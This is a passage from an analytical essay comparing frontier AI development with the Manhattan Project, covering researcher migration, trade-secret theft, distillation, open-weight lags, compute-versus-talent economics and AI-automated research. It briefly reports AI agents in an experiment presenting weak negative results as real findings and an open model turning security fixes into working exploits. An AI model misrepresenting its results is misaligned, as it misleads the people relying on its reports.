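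These changes put a rough limit on how far behind the challengers were. Suppose company A takes the lead with a new model, and company B overtakes it $t$ weeks later. If both release their models as soon as they are ready, B needed at most $t$ weeks to reach the level of A's model, so B's delay $d$ satisfies

$$d \le t$$

Because $t$ averages seven weeks, the public would usually not have waited long for an equally good model if A had never made its own.

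This calculation assumes that B did not learn from A's release. Companies also hold some models back, and a small difference in test scores may mean little, so not every new leader had really overtaken the old one. Still, 17 changes in 28 months are hard to explain if one person or one team was indispensable.

Rao's examples support the same conclusion. In the interview where he compared top researchers to the basketball player LeBron James, he said that Meta had started years after OpenAI and Anthropic but had "basically caught up", and that xAI had caught up extremely fast. He said this was because models had almost stopped improving, which has turned out to be wrong. A better explanation is that a company with enough money could hire people who already knew how to train a large model.

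The turnover in the lead is much weaker evidence that such people are common. Only a handful of companies take turns in the lead, and each may depend on a few dozen people from the same small pool. The turnover also can't show how much the inventors of a shared method matter. If nobody had invented the transformer, every company might have been slowed by the same amount, and the lead could have changed just as often.

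### Where the researchers come from

MacroPolo, which belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the most widely used figures on AI researchers' origins. For its first study it randomly chose 175 of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2019 and traced the careers of their 675 authors, using the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used the 2022 conference, which accepted 2,671 papers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, compare the two:

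| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |

The second study does not give the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in China, but these figures allow an estimate. If almost everyone at Chinese institutions took their first degree in China, the share was about $11/29 \approx 38\%$ in 2019, close to the 37% that Sheehan and Zhuang report for that year. Taking "nearly half" as 48%, the same method gives $28/48 \approx 58\%$ for 2022. China was educating a larger share of the world's good AI researchers, and probably keeping a larger share of those it educated.

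The Economist points out that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work for companies that keep their methods secret. The tracker therefore covers good researchers in general and provides little information about the few who train frontier models. Chinese researchers are important in that smaller group too. A leaked staff list for Meta's new laboratory listed half its researchers as coming from China.

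Sheehan and Zhuang, who work at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. Treating the 100 as a random sample, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

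so the true share who stayed was probably between 80 and 94%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because MacroPolo sampled whole papers and co-authors may make similar choices. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, by a research centre at Georgetown University, found the same 87% in 2022 in a different group, leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad.

Even a low rate of departure can matter, depending on who leaves. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are now among the best open-weight models.

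### Visas

Germany drove its physicists out, while the United States has kept most of its Chinese AI researchers but may be attracting fewer new ones.

Since 2018 American governments have restricted visas for some Chinese students and discussed banning them altogether. Others waited so long for renewals that they didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that border officials questioned quite a few Chinese graduate students and turned some away. In a 2021 survey of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to bring in skilled foreign workers.

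The measured effect on people already in the country is small, since 87% is close to the roughly 90% of Chinese doctoral graduates who have historically stayed. The effect on new arrivals is harder to measure. More Chinese researchers were staying in China by 2022, but the pandemic had closed borders, and Chinese companies had begun to offer frontier AI work. None of these studies separates visa policy from the other causes, and the H-1B fee is too recent to have affected their data much.

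Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that restrictions weaken American research more than they harm China. This is plausible because most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed and worked for American institutions. But visa policy can affect only people who want to come.

### DeepSeek's authors

Many of DeepSeek's researchers have never worked or studied outside China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers, and in June 2026 extended the study to the 356 people who wrote seven papers. They found career records for 271 of the 356, and 145 of those (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. This group includes ten of the 31 people who appear on every paper.

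The Hoover study also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, whereas only 10% went back in the Carnegie study. The results differ because the studies started with different groups. The Carnegie study tracked where people who were in the United States in 2019 went. The Hoover study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, who were likely to be in China anyway. The Carnegie figure is therefore a much better guide to the chance that a Chinese researcher in America will leave.

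The Hoover study is more useful for showing who can build a strong model. It describes the 80 people with American experience as the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. The median for the whole pool is 681, but a few heavily cited papers can raise an average far above the median, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Citation counts rose partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.

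American training may well have helped DeepSeek, but more than half of its authors with known careers had never studied or worked outside China. They still helped build models that compete with American ones. An estimate that counts only people who have worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta would leave them out.

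## Can AI know-how be kept from rivals?

The DeepSeek authors whose careers have been entirely in China did not learn their skills in an American laboratory. They may have learned from published papers, downloadable models or the answers of American chatbots, or worked things out themselves. Other companies have gained know-how by hiring people, and occasionally through theft. Each route passes on different knowledge, and blocking one may leave the others open.

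### From open papers to closed reports

Leading laboratories used to publish their methods in some detail. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, for example, gave the model's number of weights ($N$ = 175 billion) and the number of text fragments in its training ($D$ = 300 billion). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment, so any reader could estimate how much computing a rival would need:

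$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

OpenAI gave neither number in its 2023 report on GPT-4 and did not explain how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. Such secrecy is now normal at the big American companies. Epoch AI lists a training-compute figure for the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

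Companies that are behind have less to lose by publishing. The Soviet bomb programme was much less secret than the American one, and Ord suggests a similar reason. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the programme's Moscow laboratory, a child told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

A paper gives a rival an idea and some evidence that it works, but the rival still needs chips, data and engineers who can fill in what the paper leaves out. The rival also has to read the paper and see why it matters. In 1940 Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review*, the same year that Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep his carbon measurement secret. According to Ord, the countries that needed the assessment most seem not to have noticed it. AI companies are probably more attentive, since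 many of their researchers follow new papers closely.

### Employees and the files they take

Researchers who change employers remember which experiments failed, and no contract can erase that memory. The new employer still lacks the old one's code, data and chips, though some employees have tried to take some of these with them.

Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020 for stealing a trade secret. The Justice Department quotes the judge as calling the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence.

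The case of Linwei Ding, another Google engineer, involves AI more directly. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was discussing a job with one Chinese start-up and founding another. The documents described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's company about Google's system: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google identity card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was promoting the company in China.

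In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence of that intent or knowledge was too weak, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a brazen theft. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

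The Justice Department's list of what Ding took does not include model weights. The files might have helped a company organise a supercomputer, but the company would still have needed to obtain thousands of advanced chips. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding stole secrets, not that anyone built a working supercomputer with them. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how much a rival can gain from stolen documents.

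Stricter security could drive away researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country, where officials won't let them leave until they reveal confidential ideas. The paper notes that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. It argues that removing them would drive talent abroad and still not stop a superpower's spies. It recommends enough security to stop terrorists and employees who want to leak models on principle. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the main danger is terrorism, but it means accepting that a rival government will probably get the ideas.

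### Models that anyone can download

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model, study it, train it further and remove its safeguards. But outsiders usually don't get the training data or the records of failed experiments, so they can't easily build its successor.

The best open-weight models are now very useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), judges that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open-weight models can also do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, it turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

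### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A company might send a rival's model a hundred thousand programming problems and train its own model on the answers. The company's model then gets better at similar problems, even if nobody there knows how the rival trained the original. The company can also use the rival's model to write new problems or to grade its own model's attempts. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

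In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, vision |
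| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

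Anthropic agrees that distillation itself is legitimate but says the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Fortune (2026) describes this as an alleged violation of corporate law, a stronger claim than Anthropic made. An obvious reply to Anthropic is that everyone distills models, and Fortune also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's post describes its evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to partly trust its identifications.

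Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that. If each supplied 2,000 fragments of text, an invented but plausible figure, 16 million of them would supply

$$16 \times 10^6 \times 2{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{10}$$

fragments. That is about 0.3% of the ten trillion or so that a large model might need for its first long stage of training, so Claude's answers can't have replaced that stage. They could have mattered much more in the later stage, which uses far less text but needs it to be very good. To find out how much, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

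Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits because large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. That reasoning is sound up to a point. A company that distils still needs a good model of its own to improve and the chips to train it, and it can't copy anything new until its rival releases another model.

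Distillation is hard to stop because a company can't sell a model's answers while hiding them from its customers. Los Alamos had no customers.

### Ord's forecast of leaks

In 2022 Ord predicted that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. A project that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would have almost no time before its rivals caught up. He concluded that safety research has to happen alongside the work of building the AI.

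The prediction rests on Soviet spying, and the delays in his own account vary with what counts as the breakthrough:

| Breakthrough | What spies reported to Moscow | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD report, July 1941 | Summary of the report, September 1941 | 2 months |
| First working reactor, December 1942 | Reactors could use natural uranium, March 1943 | 3 months |
| American idea of a plutonium bomb, May 1940 | Plutonium could be used in a bomb, March 1943 | 34 months |
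| Fermi and Szilard's reactor lattice, July 1939 | Reactors could use natural uranium, March 1943 | 44 months |

Two of these delays were longer than Ord's upper limit when measured from the first idea, but close to his lower limit when measured from a finished report or a working machine. This is partly because Soviet spies had no big success against the British and American work until September 1941. Ord also considers the objection that the Soviet Union was unusually lucky to have so many foreign communists to recruit. He replies that a belief in open technology might motivate leakers in the same way.

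AI companies aren't a direct test of the prediction, because it assumes much stronger security than they have. Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy could break into most of them with a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. If Ord is right about Los Alamos, ideas should leak from these companies at least as fast.

Two cases fit his range. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model of that kind, followed four months later but had not fully caught up.

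This supports Ord only weakly. The top of his range is twelve times the bottom, so many outcomes would fit it, and neither case shows that a secret leaked. OpenAI had described o1's training only in general terms, but the model's release showed every competitor that the approach worked, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked.

### What the open-weight lag measures

Epoch has published several estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones:

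| Published | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Index of cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The table suggests that the lag is longer than four months for some important skills. Only the first two figures use the same measure, so the table doesn't show that the lag doubled in a year.

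A four-month lag can also give the wrong impression of how far behind open models are. Using another index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then the best closed model scored 60, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Epoch's average gap in May was 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

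The lag is not a measure of leakage either. Suppose that a rival would learn an idea through a leak after $A$ months and would discover it independently after $B$ months. If it then needs $R$ months to build and release a model, the lag is

$$L = \min(A, B) + R$$

If $L$ is four months and $R$ is two, the rival had the idea within two months, but these numbers don't show whether it leaked or the rival found it independently. This matters for policy because stopping every leak would lengthen the lead by only one month if $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, but by 22 months if $B = 24$. Distillation can also shorten $R$, even when the rival never learns the idea.

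The history of plutonium shows how easy it would be to mistake independent discovery for a leak. Turner and von Weizsäcker proposed their new bomb materials only two months apart, but von Weizsäcker had worked from published physics.

The four-month lag is also based on public release dates. A company may keep a finished model private for months, in which case the true lag is longer. Some open-weight models come from OpenAI and Google themselves, and those releases don't show that a rival obtained their know-how. The lag therefore helps estimate when the public can get a given ability, but it is poor evidence of whether secrecy works.

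### Copied weights and copied blueprints

A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because they are the result of all the research, data and computing that went into the model. The Soviet Union could not use Fuchs's description of the bomb until it had made plutonium, but someone who steals weights needs only chips to have a working system, and can run more copies with more chips.

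A leak of model weights is also permanent. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about this kind of public release than about theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists could then use the model too. Fissile material, by contrast, can't be copied, and a country that gives some away has less of it.

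A thief who gets a model's weights doesn't learn how to make the next model. Britain was in a similar position after it bought American Polaris missiles instead of developing its own long-range missiles. According to Ord's list, the purchase gave Britain these missiles in 1968, three years before China and 17 years before France, but its engineers hadn't done the work that would have taught them to design a successor.

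A stolen AI model may be useful to a rival for less time than a stolen bomb design. A bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city, but a model stolen today may be well behind the best models within a year. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or have the researchers and chips to improve the stolen model.

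## Is AI held back by people or by compute?

To improve a model, a company needs researchers who can think of better methods, and it needs chips to test those methods. In Ord's terms, the researchers supply insight, while the chips, buildings and electricity are grind, which money can buy. Insight and grind are harder to separate in AI than they were in the bomb programme. Frisch and Peierls could show on paper that a bomb was feasible, but someone with a new idea for training a model usually has to run experiments to see whether it works.

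### Comparing the budgets

In 1944, its most expensive year, the American bomb programme cost about 0.4% of GDP. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If American GDP is about $31 trillion, that is 2.3%, nearly six times the bomb programme's share.

The two figures cover different things. Much of the companies' investment pays for data centres that store customers' files, run search engines and answer chatbot users' questions, and some of these data centres are outside the United States. The investment figure also leaves out salaries and most running costs, which the bomb's budget included. Ord estimates that about a third of the bomb money went on operating the plants and two thirds on building them.

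AI companies also expect customers to repay the investment, and their investors can pull out if that looks unlikely. The US government expected no income from the bomb, and by Ord's calculation the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending.

AI research clearly involves plenty of laborious work, but that doesn't show whether more researchers would speed it up. Researchers' share of the cost offers a clue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, compared with 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost for all its science.

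Researchers' share of the budget is more informative in AI, because companies bid against each other for researchers. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on researchers adds as much progress as the last dollar it spends on anything else. Spending a third of the budget on researchers then implies that 1% more researchers would increase research output by about 0.33%. This estimate holds only for small changes, so it can't show what would happen if a company had a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips.

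### Doing more with the same chips

Researchers mainly contribute methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better methods cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average improvement of

$$700^{1/7} \approx 2.5$$

times a year. Estimates for AI as a whole vary much more:

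| Published | What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pretraining, the first long stage of training | 3 times |
| 2025 | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times |
| 2025 | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times |
| 2025 | All stages of training and use | 3.5 times |
| 2026 | All stages of training and use | 10 times |

Over three years, the lowest of these rates would cut the required compute to about a third, and the highest would cut it to a thousandth.

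Part of the spread comes from what each estimate covers. Estimates of pretraining miss the large improvements in later stages of training. Nobody measures the effect of better methods directly, either. Analysts work out how much improvement extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to methods. Any error about compute therefore distorts the estimate for methods, and companies have published little about their compute since 2024. The amount attributed to methods can also include gains from better training data, which the researcher Beren Millidge argues account for most of the progress.

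Some methods also help only when a company has a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability $C$ depends on the quality of methods $A$ and on training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ again to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real methods are probably less extreme, but the difference between small and large models in the table fits this pattern. So brilliant researchers with few chips may produce ideas that only a company with more chips can use.

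### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the compute available for research and $L$ the amount of research labour. If both matter equally, a standard formula for research output is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

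When $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments, perhaps by choosing them more carefully or learning from small ones, but below 1 they can't, because ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute. The earlier formula for the bomb, in which the scarcer of insight and grind determines the rate of progress, is the extreme case of $\sigma = 0$.

Suppose a company keeps its compute at $K = 1$ and hires more researchers:

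| Researchers ($L$) | Output if $\sigma = 2$ | Output if $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | Just under 2 |

A few extra researchers help in both cases, but the two cases differ enormously if the company has thousands of times as many researchers. It couldn't realistically hire that many people, but it could run that many AI systems that do research.

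Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages $w$ rise relative to the price of compute $r$, a company that can easily replace people with compute will use much more compute per person:

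$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

They found $\sigma = 2.58$. At that value, researchers and compute would be good substitutes, and a company whose wages doubled relative to the price of compute would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

Frontier models keep growing, so an experiment that is informative about them may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated $\sigma$ with research compute measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and got $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

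The results differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much bigger. A unit of compute cost less each year relative to a researcher's wage, but an experiment close to the size of a frontier model cost more. Which result applies depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

The first result, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards, Whitfill and Wu got 1.49, with so much uncertainty that the true value could be below 1. When they calculated compute prices another way, they got 0.89. They describe all these checks as qualitatively similar to their main result, but a value of 0.89 would make researchers and compute complements.

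A larger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so their second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two estimates may define research differently.

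Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. History may not show whether people or compute limited progress, because both grew at the same time. Staff at frontier companies roughly doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the work it analysed fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they apparently had plenty of experiments waiting. A company can be short of both chips and good researchers, so this doesn't show that good researchers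 are common.

### When a model does the research

Nobody could copy Fermi. A company that trains a model able to do a researcher's job could run as many copies as its chips allow. If $H$ people work alongside the copies, and each copy needs $c$ chips out of the $K$ that the company sets aside for them, its research labour is

$$L = H + \frac{K}{c}$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 researchers and sets aside 100,000 chips to run copies of an AI that can do a researcher's work. If each copy needs 10 chips, the company has the equivalent of 11,000 researchers. If they find a way to run each copy on 5 chips, it has the equivalent of 21,000. The Manhattan Project had no similar way to turn progress into more physicists. However, the company can't use the chips that run the copies for experiments.

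The formula assumes that a copy can do everything a researcher does. Suppose instead that AI can do a share $p$ of the work, and does it $s$ times as fast as people. If people still do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers, implies that the work people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, research goes about nine times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster barely helps, because people are still doing the remaining 10%. But if AI does 99% of the work a hundred times as fast, research goes about 50 times as fast.

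*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this difference. In the model, AI progress can increase the research labour that each unit of compute supplies, or reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The model doesn't include possible compute shortages in training or experiments, so it can't be used to determine whether people or compute holds AI back.

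Anthropic already faces something like Amdahl's law. Claude writes so much code that checking it has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the February figure at less than 1%. Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

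The increase is striking, but it doesn't mean Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers, because the people who used to do that work may now supervise it or do something else. Anthropic also rated its own work, so outsiders can't easily check the 26% figure.

OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation.

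Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

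OpenAI's spending figures show that it now uses compute for work it used to pay people to do. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

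### Good engineers, poor judges

An independent experiment gives a better idea of what agents still can't do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use, separate credits for chips, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

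The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers took, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

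The agents also sent drafts to other AI systems for review, but none accepted a draft in dozens of rounds. The reviewers identified many of the faults the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

Neither agent spent half of its budget for AI use, so a larger budget would probably not have saved its paper. Both lacked judgment about what was worth doing and when to start over. This suggests that people with that judgment could remain scarce even if companies can produce unlimited engineering labour.

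The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's software and its GPT-5.6 Sol model and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software doesn't fully explain them. Stronger models have appeared since, and AI has caught up quickly on narrower research skills. In a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' success rate at reproducing published results from the original code and data rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

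### Does AI progress feed itself?

Better AI can speed up research that produces better AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Let $r$ be the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. From past trends, Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes AI methods about 1% more efficient. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. One extra point therefore leads to about $6.5r$ further points. Progress can accelerate without more people or chips if that is more than one point:

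$$1 \times r \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 0.15$$

So each point has to increase research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Spread evenly, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

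or 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from a research organisation that tests AI models, also doubts that staff can answer such surveys accurately. A twofold gain would mean only 4% per point.

The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast methods have been improving. The first number in the calculation, 1, comes from assuming that methods and research effort have both tripled each year. Keeping everything else the same, the other estimates of progress in methods give very different thresholds:

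| Yearly improvement in methods | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, a 9% gain per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. The tenfold estimate is recent, and research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold, so this doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. But the conclusion that AI is below the threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also expect $r$ to rise as models improve.

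In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A smaller acceleration is still possible, and METR points out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Who would be scarce, and would chip controls work?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track chips, much as they track fissile material, and to equip the chips with features that report their location. Such controls slow a rival less if its researchers can make up for the missing chips.

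Suppose a rival has as many researchers as the leading country but only a tenth of its compute, so $L = 1$ and $K = 0.1$. With $\sigma = 2$, its research output is 43% of the leader's, and it could match the leader with 2.8 times as many researchers. With $\sigma = 0.5$, its output is 18%, and no number of researchers could raise it above 20%. Moving from $\sigma = 2$ to $\sigma = 0.5$ therefore makes chip controls matter much more and visas and hiring much less.

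Better methods gradually weaken controls, even if researchers can't replace compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a rival with a tenth of the chips can reach today's frontier after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years. That is almost six years at $g = 1.5$, about two at $g = 3$, and one at $g = 10$. The rival would have to know the new methods, and the leader would have moved on by then. But a control meant to keep one particular dangerous ability from a rival would work only for a while. Designers also learned to make bombs with less fissile material, but they couldn't cut the amount by two thirds every year. If the best new methods work only with a lot of compute, as the figures for small and large models suggest, chip controls will last longer.

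AI that does only the engineering would make ordinary programmers less scarce and people with good research judgment more valuable. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each of those 100 might be harder to replace than any researcher is now. A rival could gain a lot by hiring a few of them, though it would also need the chips to run their AI agents.

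If AI could do all the research, the shortage of researchers would largely become a shortage of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. Chip controls would then limit a rival's research workforce as well as its experiments. Securing model weights would also matter more, because a thief could use a stolen model to help build its successor.

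## Would one government project for AI work?

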